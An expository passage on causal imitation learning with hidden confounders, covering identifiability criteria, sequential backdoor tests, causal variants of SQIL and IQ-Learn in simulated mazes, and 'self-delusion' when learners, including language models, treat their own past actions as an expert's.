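An arrow in a causal diagram does not show under what conditions one variable affects another. Jamshidi and colleagues describe a driver who adjusts to a speed limit that is missing from the records. In heavy traffic, the driver's speed does not depend on the limit. Because of this context-specific independence, a clone can match the driver in heavy traffic, though not necessarily elsewhere.

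Such knowledge can make an expert imitable in every situation, even when the ordinary diagram fails the test. Suppose some streets have an ambulance lane, and the camera shows which ones do. On those streets, the driver brakes for sirens out of habit, but the sirens do not affect whether braking is correct. The other streets are jammed. Sirens there do affect whether braking is correct, but the driver brakes for the queue whether or not a siren sounds. The ordinary diagram needs arrows from the siren to both the action and the outcome. But the siren never affects both on the same street, so a clone that takes the type of street into account matches the driver.

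Jamshidi and colleagues prove that testing each context separately gives the right answer if nothing affects the context variables except other context variables. Without that condition, passing every test is necessary for imitation but may not be enough. Deciding whether imitation is possible is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely. However, in randomly generated diagrams with hundreds of variables, using this knowledge for only three context variables considerably raised the share of imitable cases.

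Context can also reveal a policy's effect on a surrogate. In a pricing example, hidden demand affects both a company's prices and its sales, but during a recession the company sets prices without regard to demand. The recession records therefore show how prices affect sales. In a synthetic test based on a more general version of this example, the expert's reward averaged 1.367, the proposed method's averaged 1.358, and two simpler forms of cloning averaged 1.194 and 1.193. The pricing calculation assumes that a recession does not itself change how many customers buy at a given price, which is doubtful for a real company.

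### If the diagram is wrong

All these results assume the diagram is known. It has to come largely from knowledge of the task, because records of people acting usually fit more than one diagram. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* that such knowledge is not always available. Recent work has extended the approach to long robotic tasks, but Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) still assume a known diagram in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*.

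Leaving a needed arrow out of the diagram is more dangerous than adding an unnecessary one. An unnecessary arrow can make the test fail for an expert who is in fact imitable, but it cannot create a false guarantee, since inputs that close every backdoor path in the larger diagram also close them in the smaller one. But if someone leaves out the tail light's effect on the reward, cloning from speeds and positions passes the test even though the clone earns 0.5 instead of 1.

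The footage would not reveal this error, because it shows neither the light nor the reward. Data can sometimes show that a diagram is wrong, for example when two recorded variables that should be independent are correlated. But an arrow into an unrecorded reward is hard to check this way, and whether imitation is possible often depends on such arrows.

Methods that rely on other assumptions have a similar weakness. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses earlier parts of each demonstration to correct for hidden variables, but states that the necessary conditions do not hold in every real application.

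### Less demanding standards

Requiring a match in every compatible model protects against surprises, which Zhang and colleagues consider an advantage for safety. But a single contrived model, such as the one with two coins, is then enough to make an expert count as not imitable. In practice, a policy may still come close to matching the expert. When the researchers trained policies on 100 random front-door models in which an exact match was impossible, the expected reward differed from the expert's by 0.021 on average, compared with 0.003 in models that allowed an exact match.

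Tagor and colleagues deliberately work with such approximations. In one of their simulated tasks, an ant-like robot must cross a maze without seeing which way it is facing, so the conditions for exact imitation do not hold. Its compass is also misleading, because a hidden wind affects both the reading and the difficulty of reaching the goal. Their methods leave out the compass and use the remaining sensors. Across all the tasks, these methods averaged about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate, while methods that ignored the causal structure almost never succeeded. The researchers designed the tasks to contain misleading sensors, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

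Exact matching also excludes policies that outperform the expert. In the radio example, a car that never brakes is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the driver, but its reward distribution differs from the driver's. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore require only that the imitator's expected reward be at least as high as the expert's.

Even this cannot always be guaranteed. Ruan and colleagues prove that if hidden variables may affect the action, the reward and the next state, and every action has some chance of appearing in the records, then some model fits the data but makes every policy do worse than the expert. Their argument for a single decision also applies to the original siren example, if the records include whether each act was correct. As with the button and the lamp, the records are consistent with any success rate from 0.5 to 1 for either braking or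 driving on. In the worst case, both succeed half the time, as does any policy that mixes them.

In general, the lowest possible reward for an action x in a state s is

E[Y | s, x] × P(x | s),

if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The expert's expected reward in that state is the sum of these quantities over all actions. An imitator's worst-case reward is only a weighted average of them, and an average of several positive numbers is always less than their sum. To get a guarantee, the learner needs further assumptions. Ruan and colleagues develop methods for tasks in which the hidden variable affects only the reward or only the next state.

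Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, aim to match the expert's actions rather than rewards. Their target is the action the expert would choose most often if someone set the visible state from outside while the hidden variable kept its usual distribution. Suppose that, at a medium distance from the car ahead, a driver brakes only on wet roads. Roads are wet 30 per cent of the time, but 80 per cent of the recorded moments at this distance are on wet roads, because drivers leave more room when it is wet. A clone that copies the most frequent recorded action will brake at this distance. Bo and Ghassami's target action is to drive on, because roads are dry 70 per cent of the time.

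On the same roads, that choice would agree with the driver in only 20 per cent of medium-distance moments, compared with 80 per cent for the clone. But that choice has the advantage of not depending on the link between distance and wetness, which may differ elsewhere. The learner can work out the target from noisy measurements of the hidden variable, such as wheel slip, if the measurements meet certain conditions. However, agreeing with an expert most of the time does not guarantee a similar reward, because the rare disagreements may cause accidents.

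## Imitation over many decisions with hidden variables

An imitator that takes over a car has to make all of the driver's many decisions on a trip. The π-backdoor criterion of Zhang and colleagues covers a single decision and assumes the rest of the system stays the same. Applying it separately to each decision can give the wrong answer, because the imitator's later actions will follow its own policy instead of the expert's. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) provides a test for whole sequences of decisions.

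### Two coins and two actions

Their main counterexample has two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, and two actions, X₁ and X₂. Between the actions, the imitator can observe a variable Z. When the expert acts,

- X₁ = U₁
- Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂
- X₂ = Z
- Y (reward) = 1 if X₁ ⊕ X₂ = U₂, and 0 otherwise.

The two actions should therefore differ exactly when U₂ is 1. If U₁ is 1 and U₂ is 0, the expert chooses X₁ = 1, sees Z = 1 and chooses X₂ = 1, so the actions agree, as they should. The expert's actions are also correct for the other three combinations of coins, so the expert always earns 1.

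An imitator cannot see U₁, so it has to guess the first action. If it chooses 0 in the case above, Z is still 1, and even perfectly copying the expert's second action gives two actions that differ. Z combines U₂ with a fair coin that the imitator has not seen, so it carries no information about U₂, and every policy earns 0.5 on average.

In 1995, Judea Pearl and James Robins extended backdoor reasoning to several actions, and this example satisfies their sequential backdoor criterion. They wanted to predict the effect of a fixed plan, such as X₁ = 1 followed by X₂ = 0. A fixed plan does not depend on Z, so the criterion deletes the arrow from Z to X₂ before checking the first action. The only remaining backdoor path, X₁ ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y, is closed because two arrows meet at Z. But the expert's and the clone's second actions do depend on Z. With the arrow from Z to X₂ in place, the path X₁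 ← U₁ → Z → X₂ → Y is open, and it links the expert's first action to the reward in a way the imitator cannot reproduce.

### Working backwards from the last action

The sequential π-backdoor criterion of Kumor and colleagues keeps those later dependencies in the diagram. It starts from a choice of inputs: for each action Xᵢ, a set Zᵢ of recorded variables that come before it. The check then runs from the last action to the first. For each action, one redraws the diagram so that every *later* action has arrows only from its chosen inputs, as it will when the imitator is in control. The action passes if either

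- Zᵢ d-separates it from the reward after all arrows leaving the action have been deleted, or
- no chain of arrows leads from the action to the reward.

If every action passes, the imitator can match the expert's reward distribution by cloning P(xᵢ | zᵢ) at each step.

Working backwards from the last action turns the problem into a series of single decisions. If the imitator replaces the expert only for the last action, the single-decision theorem applies, and the distribution of rewards stays the same. This gives a new causal model in which the expert's final decision is the second-to-last action, so the theorem applies again, and so on back to the start. The imitator can copy the frequencies in the original records at every step, because changing a later action cannot affect what came before it.

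In the two-coin example, the second action passes with Z as its input. The arrow from Z to X₂ therefore stays in the redrawn diagram, which leaves the path from X₁ through U₁, Z and X₂ to the reward open. The imitator observes nothing before its first action, so it has no input to close this path, and the first action fails. Removing Z from the second action's inputs does not help, because the second action then fails through the path X₂ ← Z ← U₂ → Y. The imitator could still take over the second action alone if the expert kept making the first.

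### When a later action makes up for an earlier one

The second clause covers mistakes that the imitator cannot avoid but can later correct. Suppose a motorway has two exits, and each day one of them is closed at random. A driver hears on the radio which exit is open and moves into the lane for it. Further on, a sign also shows the open exit, but the driver ignores it and follows the lane. The records include the lane, the sign and the exit taken, but not the radio report. The trip succeeds if the exit taken is open, and changing lanes late does no harm.

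An imitator without a radio picks the wrong lane half the time. It then succeeds on half of its trips if it chooses its exit by the lane, as the driver did, and on all of them if it chooses by the sign. The records support choosing by the sign because the driver's exit always matched it, even though the driver never used it. If a clone takes both lane and sign as inputs, the demonstrations do not determine what it will do when the two conflict on the road, because they never conflict in the records.

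All three choices of input pass the check for the last action, but the arrow from lane to exit disappears from the redrawn diagram only when the sign is the sole input. The lane then has no effect on the outcome, so the first decision passes under the second clause. If the lane remains an input, it still affects the outcome, and the path lane ← radio → sign → outcome is open. Conditioning on the sign could close that path, but the sign appears only after the lane has been chosen.

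Testing the lane decision on its own, with the driver still choosing the exit, would wrongly suggest that imitation is impossible. But the imitator would have no guaranteed way to match the driver if the sign stood beyond the exit, or if changing lanes late could cause a crash.

### Completeness and simulations

The inputs chosen for one action affect the checks on all earlier actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Kumor and colleagues give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs, if they exist, in polynomial time. It works backwards through the diagram, looking for variables that will stop affecting the reward once the imitator makes the later decisions. If the imitator cannot take over the whole sequence, the algorithm finds the largest set of actions that the imitator can take over.

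They also prove that the criterion is complete, meaning that if no choice of inputs satisfies it, the expert is not imitable. The proof again constructs a model that fits the diagram but in which no policy imitates the expert. Like the single-decision test, the criterion uses only the diagram, so it can reject an expert who is still practically imitable.

To see how much the choice of inputs matters in less contrived cases, the researchers drew 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams and ran behavioural cloning with different inputs. The table shows the average gap between the expert's expected reward and the clone's, in per cent.

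| What the diagram calls for | Sequential criterion | Each action tested separately | Recorded variables the expert used | All recorded variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a misleading variable | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Using a variable the expert did not use | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Making up for an earlier action | 0.04 | Judged not imitable | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Imitation is impossible | Judged not imitable | Judged not imitable | 0.19 | 0.19 |

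Gaps of 0.04 or 0.05 are about what sampling error would produce. The wrong inputs did worse, as the theory predicts, but the largest average gap was only 0.27 per cent. Random models are rarely as unfavourable as the two-coin example. In a second simulation, the researchers deliberately built an unfavourable model and used driving data from highD, altered to fit the model. Neural networks that used the criterion's inputs came close to the expert's reward, while the two simpler choices of input gave biased results.

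### A maze with a misleading compass

These examples have two actions, but a robot may take thousands. Tagor and colleagues send an ant-like robot with eight joints through a windy maze, with up to 1,000 steps to reach its goal. Only the expert sees the robot's heading. Both the heading and the wind affect the compass, so using it opens the path action ← heading → compass ← wind → reward. The compass helps predict the expert's turns as long as the wind behaves as it did in the demonstrations, but when the wind changes, a policy that relies on the compass steers into walls.

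Tagor and colleagues also give a single-decision version, for which they can calculate everything exactly. A robot chooses between an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, and a sheltered one, which succeeds three quarters of the time in any weather. During the demonstrations the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the two routes are equally good. The expert cannot detect the wind and takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two thirds of the time. In calm weather the compass indicates the route the expert is facing, and in wind it indicates the other one.

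| Success probability | Wind 25% of the time (as in the demonstrations) | Wind 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that ignores the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that copies the expert's frequencies for each compass reading | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Clone that always takes the expert's likeliest route for each reading | 0.688 | 0.396 |

In the original weather, using the compass does so little harm that a noisy evaluation could miss it. In windier weather, the last clone takes the exposed route on two thirds of windy occasions and always fails when it does. Giving some demonstrations more weight, as Spencer and colleagues do to correct covariate shift, would not help. The expert's most likely choice is the route the compass indicates, whatever the reading, so a clone that predicts the expert as accurately as possible will take that route under any weighting.

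### Checking a short window

The full sequential check becomes impractical on a long task because the diagram contains thousands of variables and the set of inputs grows with every step. For a task with 2,000 steps, the check took more than four hours. Tagor and colleagues instead run the exact check on a short diagram of k + 1 steps and apply the resulting pattern throughout the task, which takes a few seconds. For instance, if the pattern includes the robot's position one and two steps ago, the policy receives those two positions at every step.

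They prove that inputs that satisfy the criterion on the short diagram also satisfy it for the whole task, under two assumptions. The causal structure must be the same at every step, and nothing from more than k steps ago may be linked to the present variables, either directly or through a chain of hidden common causes. Limiting each arrow to k steps is not enough, because several hidden disturbances, each connecting only neighbouring steps, can together leave a path open through an action outside the window.

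The choice of k also matters in practice. In a large version of the ant maze, windows of one to ten steps worked well, but most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps.

### Learning to recover from mistakes

Small errors can compound even with the right inputs. Tagor and colleagues tested causal cloning, which is behavioural cloning with inputs that the windowed check selects. It reached 88.9 per cent of the expert's success rate in a medium ant maze, where successful runs took about 300 steps, and 71.2 per cent in the large maze, where they took about 700. With a simulated humanoid in a medium maze, which took more than 1,000 steps, it reached only 30.8 per cent.

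The performance of Causal GAIL, which applies generative adversarial imitation learning to the selected inputs, dropped even faster across the same three tasks, from 84.6 to 13.1 to 0 per cent. It has to reach the later parts of a maze by trial and error before it can learn by comparing its behaviour there with the expert's.

The two new methods, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, each learn a function Q(z, x), which estimates the total future reward for taking action x when the inputs are z. SQIL, or soft Q imitation learning, gives every recorded expert step a reward r of 1 and every step of the learner's own a reward of 0. It then moves Q(z, x) towards

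r + γ × V(z′),

where V(z′) is the estimated value of the next situation and γ is a discount factor of 0.99. A step that leads back to the expert's path therefore gains value even though its own reward is 0. This teaches the learner to recover from mistakes, which cloning does not.

IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning) learns Q directly instead of assigning rewards in advance. Any Q implies a reward of Q(z, x) − γ × V(z′) for each step. Training raises this reward on the expert's steps and penalizes its square on both the expert's and the learner's steps, which keeps it from growing without limit. "Soft" refers to a bonus that both methods give for keeping some randomness in the actions. The causal versions change only z, which excludes the misleading sensor and covers a short window of readings from the others.

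In the humanoid tasks, that sensor measures ground vibration, which depends on the robot's hidden velocity and hidden earth tremors. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last row shows the best result among the ordinary versions of the four methods, which used every sensor.

| | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
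| Causal cloning | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| Best ordinary version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

Tagor and colleagues report that Causal SQIL reached 91.4 per cent of the expert's success rate overall and Causal IQ-Learn reached 89.7 per cent. They averaged the success rates over the four tasks before dividing by the expert's average, so the easier mazes affect these figures most. Averaging the four ratios instead gives about 93 per cent for Causal SQIL but only 75 per cent for Causal IQ-Learn. The large humanoid maze provides little evidence about either method, because even the expert rarely succeeded there and each imitator had only 100 test runs.

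The advantage of leaving out the compass also depends on how misleading it is. When the researchers reduced the compass's error to 15 per cent of its original strength in the medium ant maze, ordinary SQIL succeeded in 80.2 per cent of trials, compared with 86.5 per cent for the causal version. Ordinary GAIL did slightly better than Causal GAIL, since a mostly accurate compass is useful. With the error at half its original strength, ordinary SQIL and IQ-Learn never succeeded.

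These experiments test what a learner can do with the right causal diagram, not whether anyone could have found that diagram. The researchers built the hidden disturbances into the simulators, changed them between training and testing, and supplied the diagram that showed which sensor to exclude. Training scores would not have been enough to identify that sensor, because as long as the disturbances stayed the same, learners that used it did about as well as learners that ignored it, and sometimes better.

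Part of the improvement over causal cloning comes from practice in the simulator, where both new methods trained for up to two million steps. Cloning used only the recorded demonstrations. Tagor and colleagues call the new methods off-policy because they can reuse steps from earlier versions of the policy. But like DAgger, the methods also learn from situations their own actions produce, though they never query the expert. A real car or robot could not safely practise this way without a good simulator. The expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning, so the results do not show how well the methods would learn from human demonstrators.

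The theorem about short windows also does not guarantee success in the ant mazes, because the hidden heading breaks the condition for exact imitation. The remaining sensors were informative enough for a good approximation in these simulations, but that might not be true elsewhere. The window assumption would also fail if a hidden influence, such as a destination known only to the expert, lasted for the whole task. The learner would then need a longer history to work out where the expert was going.

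## Learners that read their own actions as the expert's

A long history can help an imitator work out where a driver was going. If a car has turned towards the airport at three junctions in a row, it is probably heading there. But once the imitator takes over, more and more of the history consists of its own turns. If it chooses a turn at random and then treats that turn as the choice of a driver who knew the way, it will become more confident about a destination it picked by chance.

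*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "self-delusion" for the error a learner makes when it treats its own past action as evidence about the world, as if an informed expert had chosen it.

### The prize and the frog

Their simplest example has two closed boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

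Someone who watches the expert reach for box 1 can correctly infer that the prize is there. An imitator trained on the records opens each box half the time, as the expert did. If it opens box 1 and draws the same inference from its own action, it will predict a prize with certainty, although the probability is only 0.5.

Let θ be the box with the prize, a the opened box and o its contents. For the expert's action, the intent reading from the two-button machine gives

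P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

When the imitator acts, its own rule for choosing a box replaces the expert's rule, P(a | θ). The imitator does not know θ, so its rule gives box 1 the same probability wherever the prize is. That factor cancels, which leaves

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The two formulas differ only in the action likelihood, P(a | θ). Without it, the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at 0.5 until the imitator looks inside.

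Dropping the action likelihood is correct here because the prize was in place before the choice. If a host instead placed the prize after the choice, in whichever box the imitator chose, the imitator would be right to expect a prize. The imitator therefore needs to know the causal order as well as the recorded probabilities.

When the imitator makes only one choice, the error does not affect the outcome. It finds the prize half the time whatever it expects. Self-delusion hurts performance when later actions depend on the mistaken inference.

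### A failure that raises confidence

Ortega and colleagues show this with a multi-armed bandit, a set of slot machines ("arms") that pay out at different rates. One of the five arms is the best throughout a run. It pays with probability 0.75, and each of the others pays with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator knows all these probabilities and can see whether each pull pays, but it doesn't know which arm is best.

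Suppose the imitator begins by pulling arm 1, which does not pay. Each arm had a prior probability of 0.2 of being the best.

| How the imitator reads its pull | Weight for "arm 1 is best" | Weight for each other arm | Probability that arm 1 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the expert's | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 | 0.03 ÷ 0.09 = 0.33 |
| As its own | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.05 ÷ 0.65 = 0.08 |

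If the imitator reads its own pull of arm 1 as the expert's, the failure raises its probability that arm 1 is best from 0.20 to 0.33. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, and a failure is a third as likely, so together they double arm 1's odds against any other arm. Each further failure doubles those odds again, and five failures in a row bring the probability to 0.89. An imitator that reads the pulls as its own would put it at about 0.001 after the same five failures.

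Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls for imitators that read their pulls as the expert's, and three for imitators that read them as their own. Two of the first three imitators settled on a wrong arm. All three of the others tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling the best one.

### When a clone gets stuck

Behavioural cloning leads a learner to read its own actions as the expert's because the expert chose every action in the training data. Those actions are evidence of what the expert knew, so a good predictor learns to use them that way. It continues to do so when it has chosen the past actions itself.

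The consequences depend on the task. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) compares two learners on five-armed bandits, across many combinations of how often the expert pulls a wrong arm and how often the feedback is wrong. One learner keeps the action likelihood for its own pulls, as off-policy methods implicitly do, and the other drops it, as on-policy methods do. After 2,000 steps, the on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

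The off-policy learner matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, and a slight change in either error rate could switch the outcome. Swamy and colleagues call these abrupt changes phase transitions. In one setting, the learner picked an arm at random and was still repeating it after 2,000 steps, even when it had constant evidence that another arm was better, so it succeeded in only one run in five. Repeating the previous action regardless of new evidence is called latching.

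The transition occurs where the evidence the learner takes from its own actions equals the evidence from feedback. In the bandit of Ortega and colleagues, the expert prefers the best arm to any given other arm by 6 to 1, while the feedback is right 3 times for every error. The learner treats its own pulls as the expert's choices, so repeatedly pulling a wrong arm makes it more confident in that arm, despite the failures. If the feedback were right 9 times for every error, the failures would outweigh the pulls and the learner would switch arms. The two are equal at 6 to 1, when the feedback is right about 86 per cent of the time. A more careless expert is safer to clone in this respect, because a past action then carries less information about the best arm. Swamy and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations.

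More demonstrations would not have helped the off-policy learner, because it already used the exact probabilities. This distinguishes it from a clone that copies past actions when nothing is hidden. But the two problems can produce the same behavior. Swamy and colleagues list several driving systems that kept repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration command, and either problem could explain this.

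### Asking what the expert would have done

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method, counterfactual teaching, that makes a learner read its history correctly. Each training run starts with a random hidden fact, such as which arm is best, and only the expert learns what it is. Every step then has three parts:

1. The learner gives a probability for each action the expert might take.
2. The learner draws its own action from those probabilities, and the environment responds to that action.
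3. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the learner incurs a loss of −log of the probability it gave to that action.

The loss depends on the learner's prediction of the expert's action, not on the action the learner took. The learner chose its past actions without knowing the hidden fact, so only their results carry information about it. A network that minimises the loss therefore learns to use the results and ignore the choices. With enough training and capacity, it approximates the expert's action probabilities given do(past actions) and the observations. It can then adapt to a new bandit without further training.

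DAgger also queries the expert, but to correct covariate shift, so it offers little benefit to a learner that can already predict the expert's action probabilities exactly. Ortega and colleagues argue that the learner must query the expert when a relevant fact is hidden, because cloning stays biased however large the dataset or the model. DAgger could not help in the siren example because the history held no clue to whether the siren was sounding. In contrast, the best arm stays the same, so the learner can gradually find it.

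Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert's answers. If a record begins with the expert pulling arm 1 but the learner chooses arm 3, the record does not show what arm 3 would have paid. Switching to a record that begins with arm 3 brings back the bias, because experts who pulled arm 3 mostly did so because it was best. The first pull in those records pays 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55 per cent of the time, but a learner's random pull of arm 3 pays only 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35 per cent of the time. A dataset with every possible sequence of pulls would have the same problem. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from records alone requires assumptions about the hidden variable, and in 2021 they called it an open problem.

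### Matching the expert eventually

An imitator that has to discover a hidden fact will make mistakes at first. Swamy and colleagues therefore ask whether it matches the expert *on average* over a long task. They define the average imitation gap as

(the expert's expected total reward − the learner's) ÷ T,

where T is the number of steps. They prove that an on-policy learner can bring this gap down to zero as T grows, under three conditions:

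- A long enough history reveals what the learner needs to know about the hidden context.
- Some policy available to the learner eventually acts as the expert would, given that history.
- The expert could recover from any single mistake at a limited cost, H.

For methods like DAgger, the long-run gap is at most H times the learner's long-run error. The bound for cloning instead adds up the errors from every step, including the unavoidable ones at the start, and in some tasks the gap is that large. The guarantee also covers methods such as GAIL, which compare the learner's own runs with the recordings. These methods need neither an expert to query nor the recovery condition.

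Swamy and colleagues tested cloning and DAgger on two simulated robots that had to run at a hidden target speed. One, a two-legged runner, could sense only whether it was going too fast or too slowly. The other, an ant-like robot, received the target speed at step 200. Giving the clone the last five steps of history made it perform worse on average. DAgger showed no similarly sharp drop, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it. Each method had only four runs, and the clone's decline could also come partly from ordinary copying of past actions.

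These results don't contradict the proofs by Zhang, Kumor and their colleagues that some experts with hidden information are impossible to imitate, because the two groups set different standards. In the impossibility proofs, an expert counts as imitable only if the imitator can match it exactly in every model that fits the diagram. The bandit fails that standard because on the first pull the expert picks the best arm 60 per cent of the time and the imitator only 20 per cent, but these early mistakes hardly affect the average over 2,000 pulls. Swamy and colleagues also assume that the hidden fact lasts, whereas in the impossibility proofs it typically affects one action and leaves no usable trace. A long task would not help an imitator if the best arm changed at random before every pull.

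### Learning from effects alone

A human driver who has heard the weather forecast slows down for ice that nobody can see. A car that imitates such drivers might infer from its own high speed that there is no ice. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) uses this example to introduce a method that avoids the error without querying the expert.

They first prove that recordings alone can be enough under strong assumptions. The hidden fact must stay fixed throughout each recording, and there must be infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long and with every action taken infinitely often in every state. In the bandit, such a recording shows how often each arm pays and how often the expert pulls it. A learner can compare the results of its own pulls with the payout rates in each recording, then imitate the expert in the recordings that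 fit. It ignores the expert's choices when judging the fit, so it never treats its own choice of arm as evidence.

Real recordings are too short for this, so the practical method lets the learner explore the environment, in three steps:

1. The learner acts in the environment without knowing the hidden fact. A network learns to summarise each history in a few numbers that help predict what happens next.
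2. The same network computes these numbers for the expert's recordings.
3. The learner clones the expert's actions, with the numbers as an extra input.

The first step prevents self-delusion because the learner's actions during exploration are independent of the hidden fact. The network can therefore infer that fact only from the actions' effects. It is trained with variational inference, which fits an approximate probability distribution over the unknown numbers.

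In the five-armed bandit, an ordinary clone with memory closely matched the deluded policy, while the new method closely matched the policy that treats past actions as interventions. Vuorio and colleagues then tried three control tasks: landing a spacecraft whose left and right engine controls might have been swapped, running at a hidden speed, and walking to a hidden goal. The ordinary clone did much worse than a clone that could see the hidden fact. The new method equalled DAgger in two tasks and came close in the third. GAIL beat the ordinary clone only in the landing task, although in theory GAIL can also solve the problem.

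Vuorio and colleagues generated unlimited expert data for these tests, so the results do not show how the method performs with a realistic number of demonstrations. The method also requires a safe way to explore, and it assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout a run. This assumption may not hold on a drive where one stretch of road is icy and the next is dry.

### Language models and their own words

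People write text for reasons, and with knowledge, that the text may leave out. A language model trained to predict text can use each word as a clue to what the writer knew. Ortega and colleagues point out that this inference goes wrong when the model wrote some of the words itself. Suppose a user writes the first and third words of a sentence and the model writes the second. To predict the fourth, the model should infer what the user has in mind from the user's words alone, while still treating its own word as part of the sentence. Standard training does not teach this distinction. Ortega and colleagues expect the resulting error to be small when the conversation reveals a lot about the hidden facts, and larger when it is ambiguous.

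*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper, does not know, and guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, people who named an author usually knew the answer, so the model may treat its own guess as reliable and build on it.

The researchers tested the idea with a small neural network and a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied. The network learned from experts who knew the whole code and always succeeded, so it learned to predict that the lock would open after its own guesses too. The researchers then let it play, labelled its failed attempts as failures, and trained it on those games. Their measure of delusion, the distance between predicted and true probabilities of success, fell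 from 1.39 to 0.18, but the network's accuracy in finding the code barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. It had learned that its guesses could be wrong, but this did not give it the settings of the five switches that varied.

A model can also choose an action as if someone else will take the ones that follow. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues describe, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time whatever comes next. All other sequences lose. Suppose a model learns from people who play at random, and then acts by predicting what a winner would do. One eighth of the random players' games are wins that began with a diamond, and one quarter are wins that began with a heart, so the model opens with a diamond only a third of the time. After a diamond it would always play two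 more and win, but it chooses its first card as if a random player would finish the game.

Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. Retraining the model on its own winning games reduces it. The model wins every game that it opens with a diamond and half of the others, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond opening, and the probability of one rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. The researchers prove that such retraining leads to an optimal policy if the original players sometimes tried every action in every situation. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds raised a small model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83 (counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5). The measured incoherence did not fall over those two rounds, but the theory predicts a fall only in the long run.

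Ortega and colleagues, by contrast, warn that training a model on its own text entrenches its delusions. The two claims are compatible because Douglas and colleagues also record the outcomes of the model's actions. The padlock network's data showed that its guesses had failed, whereas a web page that repeats a model's guess about "Maxwell" may contain no correction. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training chatbots on their own outputs with human feedback reduces both problems, but they did not test this on language models.

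Experiments on larger models have found related behaviour. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models coped better with a long history if it was correct, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

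This error differs from the one in the bandit, because an incorrect total is not evidence of a hidden fact about the task. It may be closer to an inference about the author, where many mistakes in the text lead the model to continue as an error-prone writer would. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons why reasoning models avoid the problem. Reinforcement learning may train them to succeed at the task instead of producing the most likely continuation, and they may rely less on earlier turns because their previous reasoning is no longer in their context. The researchers also reviewed annotated failures of language-model agents and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent, depending on the benchmark, resembled this effect, though they describe such judgements as subjective.

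Language models sometimes also latch in bandit problems. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that the small model Gemma2 2B tended to repeat whichever action was most frequent in its history, even when that action gave low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter version largely avoided this, but settled too early on the best arm it had tried. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), DeepSeek, Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4.1 chose between two equally good arms. They almost always started with the same one and tended to stay with it after early wins.

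Self-delusion would produce such repetition, but so would overweighting a few lucky results. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show a model the same history twice, describing the choices once as the model's own and once as those of someone who knew which arm was better. A model that interprets its history correctly should draw different conclusions from the two versions.

### Teachers who know the answer

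Developers often give a teacher privileged information, which the student will not have when it is deployed. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites an early driving system in which a teacher that could see the true state of the scene trained a student that saw only camera images. But an informed teacher never needs to search. An expert who knows a padlock's code, for example, never demonstrates how to try combinations.

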